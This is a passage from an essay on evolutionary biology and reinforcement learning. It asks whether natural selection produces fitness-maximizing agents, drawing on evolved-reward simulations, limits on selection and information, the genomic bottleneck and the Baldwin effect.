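Sorg and colleagues searched for the best values of b₁ and b₂ at each planning depth from 0 to 9. They ran each bird for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. At depth 0 the bird didn't plan, so its goals made no difference. At depth 8 or more it could always plan its way to the worm, and the designer's own objective was optimal. Between these extremes the separate reward helped, especially at intermediate depths. In some cases, a bird with the best separate reward did at least as well as one that was rewarded only for eating worms and could plan two steps further.

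These measurements come from one very small world, but Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage of separate rewards vanishes in general as agents become unbounded. Sorg's dissertation defines an unbounded agent with the designer's objective as the best possible way of turning past experience into actions, so no other reward could improve on it. Neither implies that the advantage shrinks steadily as planning improves. In the experiment, it first grew with planning depth, so a creature that becomes a little better at planning may at first benefit more from goals other than fitness.

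### A worm the bird cannot see

Planning further ahead does not help an agent that misunderstands its situation. In a second version, the bird can plan to any depth but sees the worm only when both are in the same square. It also assumes what it sees now is all there is to know, so it doesn't keep track of which corridors it has already searched. The last column of the table converts the results into worms per 200,000 steps.

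| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Cares only about worms | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Best separate reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded, cares only about worms | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random. It expected to find worms where it had found them before, so it kept searching the same place. The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. A bird with this reward function caught almost 65% as many worms as the unbounded agent, which remembered where it had looked and used that knowledge to plan. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in lives of 10,000 steps, where birds caught about 409 worms with the best reward function, 61 when moving at random and one when rewarded only for eating.

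The best reward depended on what the agent got wrong. In another world, two squares in the middle formed a dark room, and the agent could not tell which of them it was in. An agent that cared only about worms kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward function punished the agent for visiting places where its predictions often failed. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. Sorg compares this motive to anxiety.

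Sorg and colleagues then moved the same kind of agent to a world where a fan often blew it away from the worm. The agent's model could not represent this effect. The reward function tuned for the dark room produced 0.0782 worms per step there, nearly as many as the 0.0806 from one tuned for the fan. A reward for worms alone produced 0.0335. A dislike of unpredictable places therefore also helped with a problem it had not been selected for, though the two worlds were similar. The experimenters also tried a standard problem they had not designed, in which the agent had to swing a jointed arm above a line. A reward for height improved learning there, except when the agent's representation was very coarse.

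### Would inborn beliefs do instead?

A taste can sometimes substitute for a belief, as in the economists' models, so a learner born with good beliefs might not need extra goals. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for many learners, adding such a reward has the same effect as starting with different estimates of future reward. In those cases, selection could change the initial estimates without changing the goal.

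Singh and colleagues argue that this would often not be enough. An agent in the boxes world might be born with the estimate that boxes are worth opening, but 10,000 steps without food could erase it before it became useful. The bird that can't see the worm will plan badly however long it lives, because it doesn't remember where it has looked. A temporary push to explore would wear off, so the bird needs a permanent liking for novelty.

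The thirst penalty, by contrast, mainly helps because life is too short to learn the fitness-maximizing behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. Singh and colleagues point out that a suitable learner could do so in an unchanging world, given enough time. Some goals may therefore exist because the animal has little time to learn, and others because it could never learn what it needs to know.

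### Populations without a fitness score

In all these experiments, somebody chose a measure of fitness and compared averages over many lives. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early simulation that, like natural selection, had no explicit fitness measure. Its creatures lived among food and predators, reproduced if they gathered enough energy, and died if they ran out. They inherited a way of judging how good a situation was and learned during life to act on those judgements. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both evolution and learning than with either alone.

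A more recent simulation shows which rewards spread under such conditions. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, put circular agents in a two-dimensional world with scattered food. Eating adds energy and moving uses it up. Agents with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to produce a child. A child has to learn how to behave from scratch, but it inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes:

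reward = w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (force of movement).

Both weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was almost always positive in all five runs, and usually above 4. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, as expected if wasting energy is harmful, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, although it may make experienced agents less efficient.

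The strength of selection affected which rewards evolved. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents ate more than four times as much per step. Their reward weight on food rarely became large, and their weight on movement showed no clear trend. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to food being so easy to get that differences in reward functions had little effect on survival.

Selection also left some rewards that look like mistakes. When the world contained poison, which reduced an agent's energy, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, though they valued normal food more. Rewards for food with little energy varied from negative to positive. Genetic drift may be part of the reason, since the basic world supported only about 130 to 150 agents at a time and a weak taste for poison might do little harm. So weak selection can give agents the wrong goals, but the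 exhaustive searches show that goals other than fitness can be selected even without this kind of error.

In a later simulation, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), prey and predators evolve together, with rewards for eating, moving and seeing members of either group. Prey commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, much like an inborn fear of snakes. In some cases, however, prey evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey, and the reward for seeing other prey kept them in groups.

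Rewards can also change within a lifetime. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025), simulated creatures modified their own reward functions as they learned. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but eventually harmful, and it responded appropriately to new objects. Creatures may therefore be able to correct an outdated reward without pursuing fitness itself.

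In *Habitats* (2026), an AI planner designs each new generation of reward functions using reports on how well the agents perform and how varied their behaviour is. The planner is told to watch for a population that is becoming too uniform. This could be a good way to produce varied agents, but natural selection has no planner to protect variety, so the goals that survive in *Habitats* are weak evidence about which goals natural selection would favour.

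### Maximizers by construction

The worlds in the exhaustive searches have at most 36 squares, and their reward functions contain only a few numbers. Nobody could search every possible reward function for an animal in a forest. The experimenters also chose what the rewards could depend on, often picking features they expected to help. Sorg and colleagues, for example, included novelty because they had worked out that a short-sighted bird would need to explore. Their results show that a good reward function of this kind exists, but not how easily mutation and selection would find it.

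A more serious limit is that programmers built all the learners in these searches to maximize reward. The outer search can change what an agent is rewarded for, but not whether it pursues reward at all. Even the agent penalized for thirst has a single fixed reward function, with two terms, so it is as clear-cut as an agent rewarded only for food. The searches therefore give good evidence that fitness can be the wrong goal for a limited learner, but almost none about whether selection favours one goal over a collection of separate mechanisms. To test that, an experimenter would have to let reward-maximizers compete for the same food with agents built from separate reflexes and drives.

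## How much design selection can put into a genome

To find the best reward function, the computer searches tried nearly every option and judged each by its average result over many lives. Natural selection can only act on the mutations that happen to arise, and each one starts in a single organism that may die for reasons unrelated to the mutation. If these limits explain why organisms are messy, then selection was too weak, and stronger selection should produce more clear-cut agents.

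### Small advantages and chance

The selection coefficient, s, measures how much a gene variant changes its carriers' fitness. If s is 0.01, carriers leave 1% more offspring on average than non-carriers. The effective population size, N, is the size of an idealized population in which chance would change gene frequencies as fast as it does in the real one. It can be far smaller than the number of living individuals. For humans, geneticists often use about 10,000, because our ancestral population was small for most of its history.

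In a population of N individuals that each carry two copies of every gene, a new beneficial mutation with selective advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about (2/s) ln(2N) generations. If s is below about 1/(2N), the mutation's fate depends largely on genetic drift.

With N = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the mutation has a 2% chance of spreading through the population. Otherwise it disappears, usually while only a few individuals carry it. A mutation that spreads takes about 2,000 generations to do so, or about 50,000 years in humans.

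With s = 0.00001, the advantage is below the threshold of 0.00005, and the first two formulas no longer apply. A neutral mutation, which has no effect, spreads to everybody with probability 5 in 100,000 (1 in 20,000). The full formula gives 6.1 in 100,000 for the slightly beneficial mutation and 4.1 in 100,000 for an equally harmful one. Since harmful mutations are much more common than beneficial ones, features that depend on such small effects will tend to decay. In a population of a million, the same beneficial mutation would be 40 times as likely to spread to everybody as a neutral one, and the harmful one would almost never do so.

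### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that selection is slow even when drift is unimportant, because replacing one gene variant with another requires many deaths. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, reconstruct the argument. A selective death is one that helps to change gene frequencies, and a birth that fails to happen counts as well. Suppose that each of N individuals has one copy of a gene and that a share p of them carry the better variant. There are then s(1 − p)N selective deaths per generation, while p rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives N/p deaths for each unit of increase in p, and adding these up from a starting share p₀ to 1 gives

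total selective deaths = N ln(1/p₀).

The selection coefficient cancels out of the total number of deaths because a small advantage causes fewer deaths per generation than a large one, but for more generations. If one individual in 10,000 has the better variant at the start, the total is 9.2N, where N is the population size. It is about twice that in a typical species with two copies of each gene, and Haldane used 30N as a rough figure. He guessed that a species could sustain a selection intensity of about 10%, which allows one replacement every 300 generations.

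Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one with every favoured variant, which probably never exists. In 1970, Warren Ewens used the fittest individual likely to be alive instead, and the gap between replacements fell to about 20 generations for s = 0.01. A year later, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each derived a limit from the number of offspring a species can spare. If each adult has k offspring available for selection to act on, replacements must be at least ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations apart. This gives 97 generations for k = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, but only 13 for k = 2.

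Matheson and colleagues also present data suggesting that 10% can be much too low. Their data come from an experiment that grew 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight conditions. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective, depending on the conditions. Accidents may cause a larger share of deaths in wild mammals than in potted cress, but Haldane's 300 generations can't be a general law.

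### From deaths to bits

The geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed this cost as information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). A bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. A variant that rises from a share of p₀ to 1 adds log₂(1/p₀) bits, or about 13 bits if it starts at 1 in 10,000. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), this equals Haldane's cost in different units. Kimura estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that the gain grows without limit as the variant's starting share shrinks.

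In 1995, Robert Worden derived a limit on how fast a species can gain information expressed in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to blue eyes only. Worden (2022) restates the limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. If each pair has n offspring on average, the species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation over the long run, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. This limit applies to the total gain across the brain, the immune system and everything else.

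The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999 by comparing populations with and without sex. In his model, a genome is a string of G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Without recombination (the shuffling of parents' genes), new differences come only from mutation, and the population gains roughly one bit per generation. With recombination, children keep differing widely, and the gain is proportional to √G. For example, if each genome has 100 million positions set at random, the number of good ones varies across the population with a standard deviation of 5,000, so keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 4,000 in one generation.

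MacKay assumes that the effects of genes add up. Worden calls this absurd because enzymes work in chains, so their effects should at least multiply. But multiplying equal advantages ranks individuals in the same order as adding them, and MacKay's selection depends only on who ranks in the top half. Worden's better objection is that the parts of an eye or a brain must fit together, so whether a variant is good depends on which others are present. Useful variants also have to arise before selection can favour them. MacKay's figure is therefore probably far too high for complex organs, though it does show that selection as such doesn't impose a limit of one bit.

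### A bound that allows for chance

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information as the difference that selection makes to where a population ends up. Let ψ(x) be the probability that the population is in state x, meaning a particular mix of genotypes, and φ(x) the probability of the same state if there had been mutation and drift but no selection. The information is

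D(X) = Σ ψ(x) log₂[ψ(x)/φ(x)],

which is zero if selection made no difference. Now let X be the present state and Y the state one generation later. One can split the information in the pair in two ways:

D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y given X) = D(Y) + D(X given Y).

None of these terms can be negative. Dropping the last one and rearranging gives

D(Y) − D(X) ≤ D(Y given X).

So the population can't gain more information in a generation than selection puts into that one step.

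To find out how much that is, suppose that the next generation comes from kN independent draws of a parent, where k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. Without selection, a genotype with frequency x is drawn with probability x. With selection, the probability is xw, where w is the genotype's fitness divided by the average. The information in one draw is therefore

C = Σ xw log₂ w,

summed over all genotypes. For independent draws these amounts add up to kNC. Mutation and recombination then work in the same way whether or not there was selection, so they can't increase the difference. Averaging over the states the population might be in gives the bound:

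gain per generation ≤ kN × average C.

The proof assumes a constant population size and parents drawn independently in proportion to their fitness. It holds even if the effects of genes aren't additive. If half of a population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is one bit. For 10,000 sexual individuals, the bound is then 20,000 bits per generation, compared with one bit under the older limits.

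Populations come close to the bound only if selection on each gene is weak. Weak selection on thousands of genes at once is far more efficient than very strong selection. Suppose one of N asexual individuals has a useful mutation, and only that individual breeds. The mutation takes over in one generation, with a cost of selection of C = log₂ N. The population gains log₂ N bits, but the bound allows N times as many. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, so they got the low rate that holds for very strong selection.

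Hledík and colleagues calculate that humans could in theory have filled 10% of their genome with information in about a million generations, at 600 bits per generation, with a C of only 0.03. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection must have been strong and wasteful, and some must have reversed earlier gains. The disagreement still matters for human intelligence. Over the roughly 80,000 human generations of the past two million years, the brain would have gained less than 10 kilobytes of new design at Worden's rate of less than one bit per generation. At 600 bits per generation, the genome as a whole could have gained 6 megabytes.

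### The 25-megabyte genome

Selection also has to protect a species' existing design from copying errors. In his 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much design it could protect. He assumed that about one bit of selection per generation is typical of mammals and that the error rate is one in 100 million per DNA base. He also relied on the principle "one mutation, one death", which says that removing a harmful mutation requires one death, however harmful it is. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears when its first carrier dies, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 reaches about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. He concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, which is 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

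The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that a genome might contain far more functional DNA than selection had ever chosen, since it could also use copied or random stretches. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen but replied that copying errors would damage such DNA too, so the limit would still apply. Aaronson accepted that this was a stronger argument than the one he had criticized.

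The argument failed for a different reason, and Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay that his own simulation had contradicted it. His later *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains why. Even if every mutation requires a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, removing the worse half of a randomly mating population lowers the average by about √M. The amount of DNA that selection can protect then grows with the inverse square of the error rate. For an error rate of one in 100 million, that would be about 10¹⁶ bases, more than a million times the length of the human genome. This isn't a realistic estimate either, because real selection is far less exact than selection in the simulation. Yudkowsky still thinks,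 as many biologists do, that some limit exists, but he doesn't think anyone should calculate it his way.

Even a limit of 25 megabytes would not rule out a clear-cut agent. A single goal may take very little information to specify, while a hundred separate drives and reflexes each need their own details. If information were scarce, selection might favour the single goal. A fitness-maximizer needs far more information for its knowledge than for its goal. Samuelson and Swinkels pointed out that a creature that cared only about descendants would need to know what vitamins do, whereas a taste for carrots takes much less information. A limit on information therefore counts against a creature born knowing how everything affects its fitness, but not against one that pursues, say, food or status with great consistency.

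### The drift barrier

The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed that drift also limits how far selection can refine a trait. His main example is how accurately cells copy DNA. Since most mutations with any effect are harmful, selection favours more accurate copying. But as errors become rarer, each further improvement prevents fewer of them and has a smaller s. Once s falls below about 1/(2N), drift prevents further progress. Species with larger populations should therefore copy their DNA more accurately.

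Species with larger populations do, broadly, have more refined traits. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) report in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* that the mutation rate per generation is two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled relatives of animals and plants, which have huge populations, than in vertebrates. Among animals, the rate stays within about one order of magnitude, and they doubt that drift explains the differences between mammals. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes a similar but weaker pattern in enzymes, which work slightly better in bacteria and other cells without a nucleus than in cells with one.

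*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* disputes the explanation. It estimates where the drift barrier should lie in a range of species, and finds that all of them make many more copying errors than drift alone would explain. Baker's yeast makes over 3,000 times as many. The estimates depend on several uncertain quantities, but if they are even roughly right, selection in yeast is strong enough to make copying more accurate, and something else prevents it. One possibility is that greater accuracy takes too much time or energy. An imperfect trait, even one as simple as an error rate, is therefore not in itself evidence of weak selection.

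### When harsher selection slows adaptation

*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) shows that strengthening selection by letting only the very best individuals breed can backfire. In the paper's model, each child inherits its parent's genetic quality with a small random change. Its performance is that quality plus noise, which represents accidents of development and circumstance. The best performers become the next generation's parents, but they pass on only their genetic quality.

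Choosing fewer parents speeds up adaptation until a critical point, beyond which it slows adaptation down because almost nobody can reach the required performance without extraordinary luck. Children with exceptional genes are rare, and most of them have ordinary luck, so they miss the cut. In the limit of a very large population, the best genotype always survives if selection is weaker than the critical point and never survives if it is stronger. Talyigás and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

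The critical point depends on how noisy performance is. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the genetic changes, the ideal number of parents under the formula is the square root of the number of children, or about 316 parents for 100,000 children. Real populations approach the formula only slowly as they grow, so this figure is only illustrative. If the noise is smaller than the genetic changes, there is no critical point and harsher selection keeps helping. The same two regimes appeared in a version with sexual reproduction.

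The simulations by Hledík and colleagues point the same way. With 10,000 genes in a population of 40, extremely strong selection preserved less information than moderate selection, partly because it eliminated useful variants of other genes carried by the losers. Killing more of each generation is therefore not the same as making design matter more compared with chance. If deaths are random, for example, killing 99% of a generation selects for nothing. Strengthening selection on behaviour requires making success depend more on how well an animal behaves, for instance by reducing accidental deaths or averaging over more of its life.

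### Is it the strongest optimizer known?

People who argue that strong selection leaves agents messy sometimes add that natural selection is the strongest optimization process we know of. Its accumulated results support that claim. Over more than three billion years, it has produced immune systems, eyes and brains, and human engineers still can't build a living cell from raw chemicals.

Selection is also slow. Even on the generous estimate, the human lineage gained at most a few hundred bits per generation, and a helpful mutation with a 1% advantage usually disappears. An engineer can put a 1% improvement into every new machine within a year. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, also makes corrections without requiring any deaths.

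The most relevant standard here is how precisely selection can shape each decision, and by that standard selection looks weak. It acts on the total number of offspring that a design leaves, which depends on everything its carriers do. Suppose a gene improves the response to a rare emergency, raising fitness by 1% in individuals who face it, but only one individual in a thousand ever does. The gene's average advantage is 0.001%, so in a population of 10,000, whether it spreads depends mostly on chance. Selection could not have tuned our ancestors' responses to thousands of such situations one at a time.

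This helps to explain why animals behave badly in rare situations, but not why they lack a single goal. Suppose a mutation made its carriers reason from one goal in a thousand emergencies, with the same small benefit in each. The advantages would add up to 0.01, well above the level at which drift takes over. Weak selection should therefore be a bigger obstacle to a collection of special-purpose responses than to a general solution. But no single mutation is likely to provide the planning and knowledge that would make such a goal useful.

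Selection for wanting descendants could also be very strong today. Where contraception is available, somebody who wants four children may leave twice as many descendants as somebody who wants two. But reliable contraception has been widespread for only about three generations. DragonGod's commenter thought that another million years or two might produce people better adapted to industrial society. That is 40,000 to 80,000 generations, enough for at least 20 mutations with a 1% advantage to spread one after another, and many more could spread at once. There would be enough selection and enough time if suitable mutations arose and conditions stayed the same, but neither is certain. A mutation that made people careless with contraception would also spread just as well as one that made them want more children.

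### Bacteria, flies and people

Species with large populations offer a test of the explanation because selection can act on much smaller advantages in them. The table combines estimates of effective population size from the yeast study with the usual figure for humans.

| Species | Effective population size | Advantage below which drift takes over |
|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium | 400 million | About 1 in 800 million |
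| Baker's yeast | 10 million | About 1 in 20 million |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | About 1 in 2 million |
| House mouse | 100,000 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Human | 10,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |

Selection in *E. coli* can act on advantages 40,000 times smaller than it can in humans, and the bacteria have had far more generations. If weak selection explained why humans have no single goal, microbes and insects should be the clearest agents.

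Organisms with large populations don't appear to be fitness-maximizers. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly digest, and fails to swim towards some that it digests well. It responds to particular chemicals rather than to their food value, much as people enjoy artificial sweeteners. The fig wasps that lay extra sons beside companions unable to produce offspring make a similar mistake, although their populations are large enough for selection to remove very small errors. Large populations do seem to have better-tuned parts, such as more accurate copying of DNA and, in wasps, sex ratios close to the optimum. We would expect this if stronger selection improves adaptation-executors without turning them into fitness-maximizers.

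The comparison isn't fair, though, because the species with the largest populations are also the least able to plan. A bacterium can't find a new way to reach an old goal, however strong the selection on it. Someone who blames weak selection for the lack of clear-cut agents could reply that such an agent needs both a good brain and a large population, and that no species has had both for long.

A better test would compare species with similar brains but different effective population sizes. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* makes a similar comparison for growth. It notes that ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms with exceptionally large populations, have maximum growth rates nearly ten times those of several other groups of the same size. For behaviour, researchers could take two closely related birds or rodents, one abundant and one long confined to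 an island, and measure how consistently each trades food against safety across different settings. If selection has been too weak to make behaviour consistent, the abundant species should be more consistent.

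## How far selection on genes is from selection on decisions

Selection, however strong, only changes how common different genes are, and genes affect decisions only indirectly. They influence how a brain develops, including how it learns and what it finds rewarding. Experience then turns that brain into a mind with its own knowledge and habits, and that mind makes the decisions. This long path from genes to decisions may be why organisms are messy agents.

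### One result per lifetime

Selection acts on one result per life, the number of copies a design leaves, and that number doesn't indicate which decisions helped. Suppose an animal makes n decisions in its life, each adding a random amount with variance σ² to its fitness, and in one of them the better option adds δ on average. If the animal could see how each choice affected its fitness, it would need roughly σ²/δ² trials to find the better option. Comparing whole lives takes about nσ²/δ² lives, because the noise from all the other decisions adds up. With 10,000 decisions per life, that is 10,000 times as many observations, each of which takes a lifetime.

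Populations partly make up for this because many individuals live at once. A gene also has a larger effect if it improves a frequent decision. If the decision comes up 100 times in a life, the total gain is 100 times as large, and the number of lives needed falls by a factor of 10,000. Selection is therefore much better at shaping general tendencies than single choices.

Animals also get a constant stream of information from their senses. *Learning and evolution* notes that this stream shows only very indirectly how well an animal is doing, but evolution may be able to turn it into an internal signal of success or failure. An animal with such a signal can correct a mistake within seconds, but it doesn't pass the correction on through its genes. This is one reason Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects comparisons between evolution and the training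 of AI.

### A brain too large to list in the genome

Genes can't specify a human brain connection by connection. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the two amounts of information. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to pick out the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons. A complete list would need

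10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, but even that would hold less than a hundredth of one percent of the list.

Genomes contain rules for wiring neurons. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, so a small genome can still pass on complex behaviour. Zador gives the example of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

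Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a small set of rules can encode. They used two artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The large network did the task and the small one acted as its genome. Every unit in the large network had a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark nerve cells. The small network used the labels of two units to calculate how strongly to connect them.

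The experimenters trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits. The table compares the rebuilt network before any further training with an ordinary, fully trained one. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct for an ordinary trained network |
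|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Compression sometimes also led to simpler behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. Uncompressed networks often moved it in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Networks compressed 4.9-fold ran normally, and adapted faster when the experimenters increased gravity by half. A small genome may therefore favour general rules over special tricks, so the bottleneck is not in itself a reason to expect messy agents.

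Natural selection could not have worked this way, because each cycle of the method writes what the large network has learned back into its genome. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) explain in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that this is so hard in biology because one would have to work backwards through learning and development to find the genetic change that would produce the learned skill. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is biologically unrealistic, though they think its overall effect resembles that of Darwinian evolution. Their results show that a small genome can hold much ability, but not how easily selection would find such a genome.

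### Can genes attach a desire to an idea?

Genes can pass on a style of burrowing but might be unable to pass on a wish for descendants. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't directly attach a desire or fear to a concept that people learn. For example, the concept of death probably forms in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which Turner thinks starts out with largely random connections. Different people will therefore store the concept in different cells. Because genes don't determine which cells those are, they can't build a circuit that responds whenever somebody thinks about death.

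Signals from the eyes arrive at predictable places in the brain, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces there and connect it to reward. Turner concludes that concern for family, status or death must develop from simpler inherited circuits combined with learning.

Turner argues that concepts need not form in roughly the same place in everybody, because brain areas take on very different functions in people who are blind from birth. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in the usual place would miss it in their brains, yet blind people care about others. *Precise Traits from Sloppy Components* makes a related theoretical argument that large nerve networks probably vary at random between individuals, so each individual may have to learn how to read its own.

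In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that selection can work without locating anything in an adult brain. Genes build slightly different brains, and the genes that build the more successful ones spread. Nobody understands the full genetic recipe for a spine or a retina either, yet selection produced both. Miller is right about selection, and Turner accepts that it can favour people who avoid death. But each of those people still has to develop from a genetic recipe, which can only use what is available to a growing brain.

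Animals inherit some preferences and behaviours. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that newly hatched turtles head for the sea and that mice defend themselves against a looming shadow. Normal behaviour can also develop without practice. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* describes century-old experiments in which tadpoles behaved normally after being raised in a drug that was thought to silence their nerves. But sights and other sensations trigger these inherited behaviours, and Turner agrees that genes can use such triggers.

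A reader of Turner's essay made a better objection. Brains had circuits for fear and hunger long before they had a large cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. The thought of an armed stranger can therefore trigger an old fear response, although no gene specifies the concept of a weapon. Turner replied that this might happen but asked for evidence that this process gives genes access to abstract concepts.

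Development might also identify a concept by its cues instead of its location. For example, a brain could store the faces it saw most in infancy and treat them as family. An inherited feeling would then attach to actual relatives in most homes, though not in Taiwan's minor marriages. Genes could gain access to "my sister" or "my baby" in this way because both come with reliable sights and smells, but "more copies of my genes in later generations" has no such cues. Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting mental events at 3%. That seems too low for concepts with good cues, but the argument is convincing for fitness itself, and it would apply even under very strong selection.

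### How learning changes selection

Once animals can learn, the results of learning affect which genes spread. Hinton and Nowlan simulated this with creatures whose brains have 20 possible connections and give an advantage only if all 20 are correct. Each connection is controlled by one gene, which sets it correctly (1), sets it incorrectly (0), or leaves it to learning (?).

Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details. There were 1,000 individuals, and at the start half of the genes were question marks and the rest were equally divided between 1 and 0. Each individual could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections. If it found the correct combination after i guesses, its fitness was

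F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000.

An individual that never found the correct settings for all 20 connections had a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 correct had a fitness of 20. Without learning, only about one genotype in a million has any advantage, and 50 generations produce only 50,000 individuals. With learning, an individual that inherits most of the correct connections has a good chance of guessing the rest, so being close raises its expected fitness. Incorrect genes quickly disappeared. After 50 generations, about 55% of the genes were correct and 45% were still question marks, which left those connections to learning, although parents passed on nothing they had learned.

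The formula shows why so many question marks remained. The table gives the average result for individuals with no incorrect genes, counting a failure as 1,000 guesses.

| Connections left to learning | Average guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 639 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 440 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

Reducing the undecided connections from nine to five raises fitness by two-thirds, but fixing the last five raises it by only 3%. When Inman Harvey ran the simulation for 500 generations in 1993, undecided connections became rarer but never disappeared, because mutation kept reintroducing them. Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, add that genes take over from learning only if learning carries a fitness penalty. If guesses carried no penalty, being born with the answer would give no advantage.

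Hinton and Nowlan overstated the need for learning. They reported that populations without it never solved the problem, and argued that mating would break up the correct combination of genes faster than it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) calculated that an individual with all 20 correct genes has an average of 20/19 offspring that also have all 20, which is just enough for the combination to spread. In their simulations, reported in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, populations without learning solved the problem in 14 of 100 runs.

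In real animals, learning can both help and hinder the evolution of an inborn preference. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, let fruit flies lay eggs on either an orange or a pineapple jelly, and bred each generation only from the eggs on one of them. In some lines, they first gave the flies a chance to learn to avoid the other jelly by adding bitter quinine to it. At the start, flies laid 42% of their eggs on pineapple. After 46 generations of selection for pineapple, flies from the lines with learning laid 45–52% there when tested without quinine, compared with 41–43% in the lines without learning, so learning had helped the inborn preference evolve. In the lines selected for orange, learning left the inborn preference weaker than it was in the lines without learning. An insecticide accident had killed many of the lines,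 so the pineapple comparison at this stage rests on four lines of each kind.

Simulations also give mixed results. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) found that genes evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much.

If learning often makes up for differences in inborn behaviour, there is weaker selection for genes that fix each decision in advance. Selection still acts on how animals learn and on what they count as success. Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that a learner must be able to recognize the right answer for learning to help.

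### Reflexes, drives and plans

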